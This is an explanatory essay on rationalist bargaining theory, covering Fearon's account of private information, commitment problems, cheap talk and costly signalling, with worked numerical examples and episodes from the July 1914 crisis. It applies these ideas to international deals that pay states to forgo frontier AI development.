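# Private information and incentives to misrepresent: rationalist bargaining theory and paid restraint in frontier AI

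## Why a costly failure to agree needs explaining

Rationalist bargaining theory is an approach in international relations that treats war as a failed negotiation. It assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits and pick the option that serves them best, and it tries to explain why such governments still sometimes fight one another. By the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling was describing most conflicts as bargaining. Scholars now usually start from the version in the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

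Little of this reasoning applies only to armies. Fearon notes a parallel with lawsuits, where economists have long asked why two parties pay for a trial when they could settle beforehand and save the lawyers' fees. The same question arises for paid restraint, a bargain that some governments may come to propose. Under paid restraint, a state receives money, access, security or other benefits for not developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If both sides would gain from such a deal and it still falls through, the failure needs explaining.

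### The puzzle

Wars keep happening even though everyone knows they are ruinous. Some people explain this by saying that leaders are irrational. Others say that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thinks both matter a good deal in practice, but he sets them aside to ask whether a government with neither fault could still go to war. He does this because nobody can say how much irrationality or bad politics contributes without knowing what sensible governments would have done.

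A war ends in some settlement, such as a border, an indemnity or a change of regime. If the two sides had signed the same settlement before fighting, they would have saved the lives and money they lost in the war. This is true even for the winner, and even when the losses were small. Economists call such an outcome inefficient ex post, meaning judged afterwards. But governments know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, so their failure to sign at the start needs explaining.

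Several familiar explanations of war do not answer this question. Scholars often say that war recurs because the world has no government to prevent it. That explains why a state is free to attack, but not why it would choose war over a less damaging way to get what it wants. As usually stated, the claim that declining powers attack rising ones before it is too late has the same gap, since a rising power that is still weak has good reason to make concessions to its rival.

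### The bargaining range

Fearon makes the point with a small model. States A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share is a number between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize.

War is then worth p − c_A to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B will accept any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to having no agreement, and its two ends are the parties' reservation levels. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total the two sides would lose by fighting, so the range exists whenever that total is positive.

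In his example, two players have 100 dollars to divide and may keep whatever split they agree on. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so neither should accept less than 30. Every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Suppose instead that one player is much stronger and would win four times in five. Fighting is worth 60 dollars to the strong player and nothing to the weak one, so the range now runs from 60 to 100 dollars for the strong player and is still 40 dollars wide. An imbalance of power gives the weaker side a worse deal, but it doesn't by itself give either side a reason to fight.

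The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability of victory. The two governments may estimate it differently, but if they are rational, they know that only one number can be right and so that a range exists, even if they cannot tell where it lies. The second is that neither side prefers risk, so each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Dislike of risk widens the range, and if both sides dislike it, a range would exist even if war cost nothing. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though Hitler may have been one. The third assumption is that the issue can be divided finely enough for some feasible split to fall between the two sides' reservation levels.

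If there are deals that both sides prefer to war, the most common informal explanation of war, that both sides expected to gain from it, looks much weaker. In the 100-dollar example, each player expects to gain 30 dollars by fighting, but fighting would still be foolish when an even split pays 50. Each side should compare war with the best deal on offer rather than with getting nothing.

In a stronger version of the claim, both sides overrate their chances. If each side is certain of victory, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 dollars can give 80 to both. Milder optimism can also rule out a deal, because once each side puts its own chance above 70 per cent, each wants more than 50 dollars. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances exceeds one by more than the combined costs of fighting, as a share of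 the prize.

But the incompatible estimates then need explaining too. Fearon relies here on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same belief about it. If two rational governments disagree about who would win, each must know something that the other does not. Each should also realise this, and treat the other's confidence as evidence. Both could gain by sharing what they know and finding the deal that their disagreement had hidden, so their failure to do this still needs explaining.

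### Hidden information, broken promises and indivisible prizes

A government might be hiding its capability or its resolve. Capability is what a state could achieve if talks failed, such as winning a war or building a frontier AI system. In the war model, p represents capability. Resolve is how much a state is willing to bear to get its way. The cost terms reflect resolve because Fearon measures costs relative to how much a state values the issue. A war that does $10 billion of damage has a cost of 0.1 for a state that values the disputed territory at $100 billion and a cost of 1 for a state that values it at $10 billion, so the first state has far more resolve.

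Either can be private information, something one party knows about itself that the other cannot observe. Game theorists model this by supposing that a party could be any of several types, and that only the party itself knows which.

A state's capability can be a poor guide to its resolve. In a chapter for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned great-power conflicts from wrestling matches into auctions. Size and strength decide a wrestling match, but an auction goes to whoever will bid more, and nuclear states bid by accepting risks of nuclear escalation. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion, plausibly because its ruler cares more about keeping power than anyone else cares about removing him. Resolve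 is the most important thing to know about an opponent in such a contest, and satellite images don't reveal it.

Fearon's first answer to the puzzle is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Ignorance alone would not cause a war, since one government could ask another what it would fight for. But the answer affects the terms. A state that seems willing to fight gets a better offer, so an unwilling state has reason to sound willing, and statements it could make just as easily as a willing one change little. States also hide strength, for instance to protect a surprise attack or to avoid looking like the aggressor. The side making an offer therefore has to guess the other's limit. If it demands more, it gains more if the other side accepts, but a refusal becomes more likely. A rational government may accept some risk of war in exchange for a better deal, so war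 sometimes happens.

His other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party would later gain by breaking it, even if nothing is hidden. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to prevent it. If striking first in the 100-dollar game raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, each can expect 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 dollars from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 dollars gives both players 55. Both are fully informed and would be better off with an even split, but neither can trust the other to respect it. A state whose power is growing has a related difficulty, because it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later.

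Information problems and commitment problems call for different remedies. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) give a way to distinguish them. If conflict would vanish once every state knew the others' motives and capabilities, the problem is one of information. If some state would still want to break its word, the problem is one of commitment, and someone has to change the consequences of breaking it.

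Fearon's third answer, which he accepts in principle but finds less convincing, is that some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed alternating between the candidates. But most disputes involve many issues, and a state that cannot split a prize can offer to pay for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Indivisible prizes can also be allocated by lottery, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. When states cannot use such solutions, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize.

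He also concedes that states' secrets and the lack of a world government to enforce their promises cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not, because both conditions are always present. They help explain how bargaining can break down, but predicting when it will requires more detailed models, with particular assumptions about who is uncertain of what, and by how much.

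### From war to paid restraint

In paid restraint, a state or group of states (the payer) offers benefits to another state (the candidate state) in return for forgoing frontier AI. The candidate's reservation price is the smallest payment it would accept rather than have no deal, and the payer's is the largest payment it would make.

| In the war model | In paid restraint |
|---|---|
| The disputed territory | The advantage that frontier AI would bring the candidate state |
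| A's chance of winning, p | The chance that the candidate would succeed in building it |
| The costs of fighting, c_A and c_B | What both sides spend and suffer if there is no deal |
| The lowest share A would accept | The candidate's lowest acceptable payment |
| The most B would concede | The payer's highest offer |
| War | Continued development, a race, sanctions, sabotage or war |

Some invented figures, in billions of dollars, show how the prices arise. A candidate state believes it has a 40 per cent chance of building a frontier system worth 100 to it. The programme would cost 15, and the state expects the resulting sanctions to cost it another 5. Having no deal is therefore worth 40 − 15 − 5 = 20 to the state, which is the least it will accept for stopping. The payer thinks a successful programme would do it 100 of harm, and imposing the sanctions would cost it 10. At the same 40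 per cent chance of success, having no deal costs the payer 40 + 10 = 50, which is the most it will pay. The bargaining range runs from 20 to 50. Its width, 30, is the sum of the programme's cost, the damage from sanctions and the expense of imposing them, just as the range in the war model equals the combined costs of fighting.

A danger shared by both sides further widens the range of prices they would both accept. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, losing control of a superintelligence harms the developer and its rival alike, and the harm can exceed the value of winning. If the candidate's programme in the example added a 5 per cent chance of a disaster costing each side 100, the candidate's lowest price would fall to 15 and the payer's highest offer would rise to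 55.

Monitoring costs also narrow the bargaining range, since a payer will want to check that it is getting what it pays for. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a voluntary pause between two countries and finds that it can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, both countries could still end up racing.

None of these quantities is public. The candidate's chance of success depends on its capability, while its resolve is how much it wants a frontier system of its own and how much pressure it would bear to get one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes a signatory's incentives depend on how strongly its government believes in the risks and benefits of AI, and on the gap between the leading state and the next, which it takes to be about seven months between the United States and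 China. Outsiders can estimate the gap, but a government's beliefs are much easier to feign, and both sides have a motive to feign them. The candidate gains by seeming eager and able to build, and the payer gains by seeming not to mind much if it does.

Both prices also depend on what "no deal" means. In the mildest case, the candidate carries on as before. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a race in which two blocs develop AI as fast as they can and share a significant risk of catastrophe through malicious use, a great-power war or loss of control. A payer may also apply pressure. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, lists measures against states that flout agreed safety standards: cutting off chips and cloud computing, tariffs, embargoes, limits on financial transactions and, in extreme cases,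 the threat of military action. He would pair these with rewards such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime based on the threat of sabotage, which could arise without explicit coordination between countries.

The most extreme failure to agree would be war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that governments would launch cyberattacks or strikes on rivals' data centres. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. They add that a government might still take the risk if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that fear of such an advantage could be enough to prompt an attack,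 whether or not the advantage is technically possible. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon considers AI unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, and so thinks it does not justify preemptive attacks or an all-out arms race.

Those arguments mostly concern the United States and China. A candidate state without nuclear weapons would lack that protection against attack, but it would probably also be further from the frontier and less worth attacking. For most candidates, sanctions and losing access to chips seem more realistic threats than an attack.

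### Where the analogy is loose

In Fearon's model, both states know what the territory is worth and are unsure only who will end up with it. Under paid restraint, a candidate state gives up the option to build a frontier AI system, and nobody, including the candidate, knows what that option is worth. The system may be impossible to build, or may bring little benefit once built. One would expect this uncertainty to make restraint cheaper, and Roussel and colleagues find something similar. In their model, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side can be sure that there is a race to win.

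Doubt about whether a programme will succeed can also raise the price, because a state that keeps its programme can wait for results and stop if they are poor. Suppose the candidate in the example could find out for 5 billion whether its programme would succeed, and spend the other 10 billion only if the answer was yes. The programme would then be worth 0.4 × (100 − 10) − 5 = 31 billion before sanctions, compared with 25 billion without the chance to stop early. A candidate that understands this will ask to be paid for giving up that chance along with the programme.

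The analogy with war is even looser on whether to expect a deal that both sides would accept. In a war over territory, A gains only the territory that B loses, so fighting only destroys value and the bargaining range is never empty. Frontier AI, however, might bring a candidate state medicines and economic growth at no loss to the payer. If the payer in the example expected only 20 billion of harm from a successful programme, it would offer at most 8 + 10 = 18 billion. The candidate would still want 20 billion, so the talks would fail even if nobody bluffed. An observer who sees paid restraint break down therefore cannot assume, as Fearon can with war, that the parties missed an agreement that would have suited them both.

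A breakdown in talks over paid restraint need not be violent, which removes some of the pressure to settle. The costs of having no deal create the bargaining range, so the range is likely to be narrow where failure means little more than continued development. Fearon suggests that hidden information may do more damage when the range is narrow. Failure is also less final than in the war model, where the winner takes everything. A candidate state that turns down an offer in spring can come back in autumn with a larger programme and ask a higher price.

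## Why declared ambitions are not believed

A negotiation with only two moves can fail because of a hidden limit. In Fearon's simplest game, state A demands a share x of the disputed territory, and state B either gives way or goes to war, with no chance to make a counter-offer. Fearon pictures A seizing the land and leaving B to decide whether to fight for it, though an ultimatum would work the same way.

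### One demand and one secret

If A knew B's cost of war, c_B, it would demand the most that B would concede, which is p + c_B (or everything, if that sum exceeded 1). B would accept, and there would be no war.

Now suppose only B knows its cost, and A knows only how likely each possible cost is. The two still agree on p, the odds of winning. B will fight if its cost is below x − p, so A raises the risk of war by demanding more.

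For example, let p be 0.5, let war cost A 0.2, and let B's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to A. A demand of x, if it is at least 0.5, brings war with probability x − 0.5, so A's expected payoff is

(x − 0.5) × 0.3 + (1.5 − x) × x

A could ask for 0.5, which every type of B would accept, and be certain of getting it. If A asks for 0.7, it gets 0.62 on average, with a 20 per cent chance of war. Its best demand is 0.9, which gets it 0.66 on average, with a 40 per cent chance of war.

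Fearon also gives the general condition for the best demand. Let H(z) be the probability that B's cost is below z, and let h(z) be the density, meaning how thickly B's possible costs cluster around z. A should raise x until

h(x − p) / (1 − H(x − p)) = 1 / (x − p + c_A)

Raising the demand slightly earns A a little more whenever B accepts, which happens with probability 1 − H. It also pushes a few more types of B into fighting, and with each of them A loses the gap between its demand and what war is worth to it, x − p + c_A. A should raise its demand until the gain equals the loss. In the example, where the density is 1 throughout, this happens at a demand of 0.9, because B accepts with probability 0.6 and the gap is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If war is so costly for A that the loss outweighs the gain from the start, A demands only p and there is no war.

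Every war in the example is a missed deal. Suppose B's cost of war is 0.2. War is then worth 0.3 to B, so B would have accepted any demand up to 0.7. A would much rather have had 0.7 than a war worth 0.3, but it demands 0.9 and they fight. A has not miscalculated, because it cannot tell which type of B it faces, and demanding 0.9 does better on average across the possible types than demanding 0.7.

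The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon's game shows that they can begin without that disagreement, since both sides put p, A's chance of winning, at one half. Only the types of B with low costs fight, so A ends up at war with its most resolved opponents. A secret about B's capability, which would leave A unsure of p, can have the same effect.

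### Letting B speak first

Fearon proves that B cannot change A's demand or the overall risk of war just by saying how much it would fight for. He adds an opening move in which B can announce anything it likes before A chooses a demand. The announcement is cheap talk, meaning a statement that carries no penalty and binds nobody.

A cannot demand more after some of B's statements than after others. Suppose it did, demanding 0.6 of the territory when B sounds fierce and 0.9 when B sounds mild. A type of B that would accept 0.9 keeps 0.4 by sounding fierce and only 0.1 by sounding mild, so it sounds fierce whatever its true cost of fighting. The types that would fight over 0.9 but accept 0.6 sound fierce too. Only the types that would fight over either demand might sound mild, because their words don't affect their outcome. A would therefore know that demanding 0.9 after a mild statement means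 certain war, and it would do better to demand 0.5, which every type accepts. This contradicts the assumption that A demands 0.9 when B sounds mild.

After each statement, A makes the demand that is best given what it now believes about B. Those beliefs, averaged over all the statements B might make, equal A's beliefs before B spoke. So a demand that is best after every statement must also be best with no statement, and in the example that demand is 0.9.

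Game theorists call this pooling. Different types act alike, so observers cannot tell them apart. Pooling most harms the types that tell the truth. A state B with a cost of 0.2 is sincere when it says it will fight over a demand of 0.9, but A makes the demand anyway. Fearon adds that A may think war more likely after one statement than after another, but never by enough to change what it demands.

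State B wants A to think it resolute whether or not it is, so A cannot tell from B's declarations whether B is resolute. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the same problem with a company choosing between a demanding job and an easy one for a new employee, Sally, whose ability it does not know. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only with the ability to do it, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If the job pays so well that she wants it regardless, the company learns nothing from what she says, because she would say the same thing either way. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model of conflict, because every type of speaker wants the same response from the listener. In that model, even a small difference between types in the cost of sending a message is enough to make talk partly informative.

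### True warnings in July 1914

Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914, who had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, did not simply ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked. They hardly needed to ask Russia, because on 21 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against the Serbs. But the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier he had written to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant what it said, but it would have had every reason to give the same warning if it had planned to back down.

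German leaders thought their own warnings were meeting the same disbelief. On 26 July, Lichnowsky began to report that Britain might join a war on the side of France and Russia. The German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that Britain and France thought German talk of mobilisation was a bluff and would answer with a bluff of their own by promising Russia support. Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, describes a theory by the Chancellor's adviser, Kurt Riezler, that bluffing had become essential to diplomacy, above all for great powers that had stopped growing and needed to gain time.

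Britain was a different case. Bethmann made no pointed inquiries about what it would do, because he wanted to hide how far he was backing Austria. If that came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. For the same reason, he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then, Austria and Germany had gone too far to back off easily.

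The story fits the theory well, but Russia's statements were inconsistent. *The First World War* also quotes Sazonov telling the Austrian ambassador that Europe should not impede Austria in its dispute with Serbia, if the ambassador reported him correctly. Anyone in Berlin who wanted to believe that Russia would give way therefore had some evidence. German leaders also feared that Russia was growing stronger every year, which made them more willing to risk war whether or not they believed Sazonov's warnings.

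A state may also be unable to prove a secret capability without weakening it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew much more than Russia did about how far its own army had improved. By most historians' accounts, Japan would have preferred a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia saw no need to offer a real one. Fearon points out that Japan could not just announce that its army was good, since the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. If Japan had proved it by explaining how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

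Fearon acknowledges that he knows of no clear case, in any international crisis, of a government taking an opponent's stubbornness as a sign of greater strength and lowering its estimate of its own chances. Diplomatic records should show this happening if hidden capability often mattered. Governments do often revise their views of how willing an opponent is to fight, so the theory has better historical support for hidden resolve than for hidden capability.

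### Where talk can still carry information

Verbal warnings between governments sometimes work. A year and a half before the July crisis, Austria and Serbia were close to war, and France asked Britain what it would do if the conflict spread. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) reports that the British gave Lichnowsky an unequivocal answer about a general European war, and that Grey warned him Russia would take up arms for Serbia if Austria attacked. When this reached Berlin, the Kaiser summoned his generals and admirals, and they decided to withdraw Germany's promised support for Austria. The warning may not have been the only reason, since they also wanted time to pass an army bill and widen the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal for their new battleships, but nobody seems to have dismissed it as bluster.

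Fearon's proof would not lead one to expect this, but it covers only bargaining in which A settles on one demand after each statement rather than choosing at random among several. Fearon suspected that the result would hold without this restriction and found no counterexample, but he could not prove it.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) have since proved a very similar result in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*. They study a seller who posts a price after any number of rounds of talk with a buyer, when neither knows what the good is worth to the other. If there is only one good, talk makes nobody better or worse off, even if the seller randomises. Fearon's game has almost the same structure, with A as a seller of peace. In agreeing to peace, A gives up the value of war, p − c_A, and B will concede at most p + c_B in return.

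Talk can matter when the bargaining is a little richer. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, describe one way a party can credibly show that it is willing to negotiate seriously, which affects the terms it later gets. This can work if sounding keen makes a deal more likely but brings worse terms. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found such a trade-off in millions of online negotiations. Items that sellers listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than others, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Sellers in a hurry will accept that trade-off and patient ones will not, so buyers can infer from a round number that the seller is keen to sell. State B faces no such trade-off in Fearon's game, where fierce words, if they had any effect, would get B better terms without making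 a deal less likely.

Talk can also help when there are several issues to discuss. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser imagine a car dealer with one car, whose colour the buyer does not yet know. If the buyer first says which colour he prefers, the dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from 50 cents to $2. The buyer has no reason to lie, because a lie might raise the price of the car he wants. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) applies related work to diplomacy, including a proof that talk over several issues can convey information where talk over one conveys none. A candidate state could probably say truthfully whether it would rather have chips or a security guarantee in return for restraint, but it would still have reason to exaggerate how much of either it needed.

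The result also depends on who makes the offer. In Fearon's game, A makes a single demand and keeps everything beyond the minimum B will accept instead of war. *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter built on a similar model, finds that a state can convince others of its resolve by asking for more, under certain conditions. One condition is that both sides share what they save by avoiding war, as they would after real haggling.

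People also lie less than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin cite a laboratory study in which bargainers who could talk reached more good deals than should have been possible for self-interested players with private information. They take this to mean that some people tell the truth even when it isn't in their interest. But relying on this for paid restraint would be unwise, because people in such experiments play for small sums on their own account, while a diplomat who overstates a country's ambitions is doing a job.

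### Buying restraint from a state with a hidden price

In paid restraint, the payer makes the offer, but only the candidate state knows its reservation price, the lowest sum it would accept. Suppose the payer would give up to $100 billion for restraint, and the candidate's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80 billion. The payer names a sum, and the candidate either accepts it or continues its AI programme. Even the most reluctant candidate would accept $80 billion, so some deal would always suit both sides.

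The candidate accepts an offer of t with probability t/80, and the payer then gains 100 − t.

| Offer | Chance that the candidate accepts | Payer's gain if it does | Payer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | 62.5% | 50 | 31.25 |
| 60 | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The payer does best by offering 50, and 37.5 per cent of candidates refuse. A candidate whose true price is 70 refuses and keeps building, although both governments would have been better off with a deal at 85. A candidate that would have accepted 10 gets 50. The extra 40 is an information rent, the payment a party receives above its reservation price because that price is hidden. The payer could cut the rent only by offering less, and more candidates would then refuse.

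The payer would do better by asking about the candidate's price before making an offer, if candidates answered honestly. Suppose the payer asks whether the price is above or below 40, and believes the answer. If the candidate says "below", the payer offers 40, which any candidate with a price below 40 would accept. If it says "above", the payer offers 70, midway between 40 and the 100 that restraint is worth. With honest answers, refusals would fall from 37.5 to 12.5 per cent, the payer's expected gain would rise from 31.25 to 41.25, and candidates would do as well on average as before.

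But a candidate with a price of 10 gets 40 by telling the truth and 70 by lying. Every candidate therefore says "above", the payer learns nothing from the answer, and the offer goes back to 50. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give an example from ordinary trade in which honesty would raise the seller's expected profit from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. Relying on honesty fails there too, because a buyer who values the good at $50 would expect to gain $24 by lying and nothing by telling the truth.

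A payer therefore has good reason to ignore what governments say about their AI ambitions. Once somebody is paying for restraint, a government with no serious plan to build has as much to gain from announcing a national frontier programme, or declaring that its security depends on having one, as a government that means it. Money already spent on chips and power stations is better evidence, because a bluffing state would have to spend heavily to match it.

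The best offer follows a simple rule. Let V be what restraint is worth to the payer and R the highest price a candidate might have, with all prices from 0 to R equally likely. The payer's expected gain from offering t is

(V − t) × t/R

If the payer raises its offer t by a dollar, a few more candidates accept, and it gains V − t from each. It also pays an extra dollar to every candidate that would have accepted anyway, and the number of these grows in proportion to t. The two effects balance when V − t = t, so the best offer is V/2, half of what restraint is worth to the payer. Offering more than R would be a waste, since every candidate accepts R.

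With R at 80, the share of candidates that refuse is 1 − V/160, where V is the value the payer places on restraint. If V is 120, the payer offers 60 and a quarter of candidates refuse. If V is 160 or more, the payer offers 80 and no candidate refuses. Rents are then at their largest. A candidate that would have settled for 10 receives 70 more than it needed, and the average candidate receives 40 more. So a payer that cares a great deal about stopping a programme should worry more about overpaying than about failing to get a deal.

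The candidate's claims don't affect the offer from the payer that gives everyone 80. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) shows something similar for a broad class of bargaining problems, in which everyone knows that the best outcome requires an agreement but each party's fallback is secret. Any procedure that always reaches such an outcome must give the parties payoffs that do not depend on their fallbacks. This limits what a mediator or a fixed price can achieve.

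The rule of offering half the value depends on prices being spread evenly from zero. If the payer knew that no candidate would settle for less than 20, it would offer 60 instead of 50. The prediction that refusals vanish is more fragile, because it requires the payer to know the highest price a candidate could have. If the payer cannot rule out a government that would refuse almost any payment, no offer is certain to be accepted. The example also assumes that the payer makes only one offer. If candidates expected a better offer after a refusal, even those with a price of 10 might turn down 50 and wait.

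### If secrets are always there

Fearon concedes that secrets alone cannot explain why only some crises end in war, because secrets are always present. The years before 1914 illustrate this. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the great powers usually settled their disputes then by conference and mediation, and avoided war at several important moments. They had secrets and reasons to bluff each time.

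Fearon replies that one has to know how a cause works before asking when it will operate. The war game shows how one can then use a model to find the conditions that matter. The risk of war depends heavily on the range of B's possible costs. If they run from 0 to 1, A demands 0.9 and the risk is 40 per cent. If they run only from 0 to 0.4, A demands 0.6 and the risk is 25 per cent. If they run from 0 to 0.2, no higher than A's own cost, A demands 0.5 and there is no war, although B's cost is still secret and B would still like to exaggerate its resolve. The risk also depends on A's own cost. With B's costs again running from 0 to 1, raising A's cost from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the risk to 20 per cent.

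Chance plays a part too. In the original example, A always demands 0.9, and whether war follows depends on which type of B it faces. Two crises that look identical to A can therefore end differently. A historian comparing them would find no error by A that explains the difference, because A made the same sensible demand both times.

This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the theory hard to test. Someone would have to measure how uncertain A was, and how much it feared a war, before knowing how the crisis ended. Otherwise a scholar can always explain the outcome afterward by inferring wide uncertainty from a war or narrow uncertainty from a peaceful settlement. Even with good measurements, the theory would give only the odds of war in any one crisis, so a test would need many crises. Paid restraint is even harder to test, since there may be only a handful of candidate states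 and each may negotiate only once.

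## What makes a claim of resolve or capability credible

B's warnings fail in Fearon's game because every type of B can give them without losing anything. An action may be more credible if it is a costly signal, meaning that a party with less resolve or capability would lose too much by copying it. A large loss isn't enough by itself, because observers learn nothing from an action that a bluffer would take as readily as a sincere state.

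Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two main ways for states to send such signals. A state sinks costs when it spends money that it cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance on a nuclear programme or an AI data centre. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it is challenged and then backs down. For example, a leader can make a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning, a punishment that political scientists call a domestic audience cost.

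Hard evidence is credible because a state without the capability could not produce it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of Israeli aircraft dropping paint on Egypt's Aswan Dam during the Yom Kippur War. An air force that could not destroy the dam could not have staged that display. He adds that such displays are rare because they give the opponent time to prepare a defence.

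### How much a bluffer would pay

Slantchev works through a crisis in which a challenger can either keep the status quo, for a payoff of 0, or escalate. If it escalates and the defender gives way, the challenger gains 10. If the defender resists, a tough challenger fights, while a weak one backs down and loses 10. The defender doesn't know which type it faces. When escalating carries no penalty in itself, weak challengers sometimes try it, so the defender sometimes resists, and some tough challengers end up at war.

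Now suppose that escalating means mobilising an army, which costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger will not escalate, even if it is sure of winning, because the prize is worth only 10. Only tough challengers escalate, so the defender gives way to any challenger that does, and there is no war. Any cost above 10 for the weak type would have the same result. The tough challenger wins 10 but keeps only 5 after the cost of mobilising.

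If mobilising lowers a weak challenger's payoff by only 7, a successful bluff still gains it 3, so some weak challengers will bluff. But the defender now resists 15 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when escalating did not lower the challenger's payoff. (This assumes the defender did not already think the challenger very likely to be tough. If it did, it would give way.) A signal can therefore make war less likely even if some weak challengers still use it to bluff.

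Paid restraint is a harder case because the bluffer may gain more from being believed than the sincere state does. Suppose restraint is worth 100 to the payer, the candidate's reservation price is either 10 or 70, and the two sides split the gains from a deal evenly. If the payer knows the candidate's reservation price, it pays 55 to a low-price candidate and 85 to a high-price one. A low-price candidate therefore gains an extra 30 by passing for a high-price one, while a high-price candidate gains only 15 from a deal at 85. The payer cannot tell them apart by how much cash they burn, since the low-price candidate would be willing to burn more.

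The signal has to cost a bluffer at least twice as much as it costs a candidate whose price really is high. If an action would cost the low-price candidate 31 and the high-price candidate 10, only the high-price candidate would take it. That candidate would come out 5 ahead, after spending a third of the 30 that the deal created on the signal. If the payer instead made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer a proven high-price candidate exactly 70. The candidate would then gain nothing from the deal, so it would not spend anything to be believed.

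### Why signals can bring on a war

A risk of war can itself deter bluffers. Fearon points out that resolved states are less afraid of dangerous steps, such as moving troops, so taking one is evidence of resolve. In Slantchev's example, war against a weak defender leaves a tough challenger worse off by 1 and a weak challenger worse off by 12. If a step might start a war by accident but would otherwise make the defender give way, a weak challenger would take it unless the chance of war were above about 45 per cent. A tough challenger therefore has to run a risk of that size to be believed, and is willing to because it still expects to gain about 5.

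Tied hands create a different danger, a war that the challenger would have conceded to avoid. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 6, backing down costs 16, and even a weak challenger would rather fight a weak defender at a cost of 12. The threat makes both types of challenger willing to fight without showing which type the challenger is, and a weak defender gives way to either. But suppose one defender in three is tough and will resist. For a weak challenger, war against a tough defender costs 15, so it expects (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 15), or about 1.7, from escalating. That is better than nothing, so it escalates, even though this leads to war one time in three.

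In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either method. One attraction of tying hands is that it costs nothing if the other side backs down, whereas a state that sinks costs has already spent the money.

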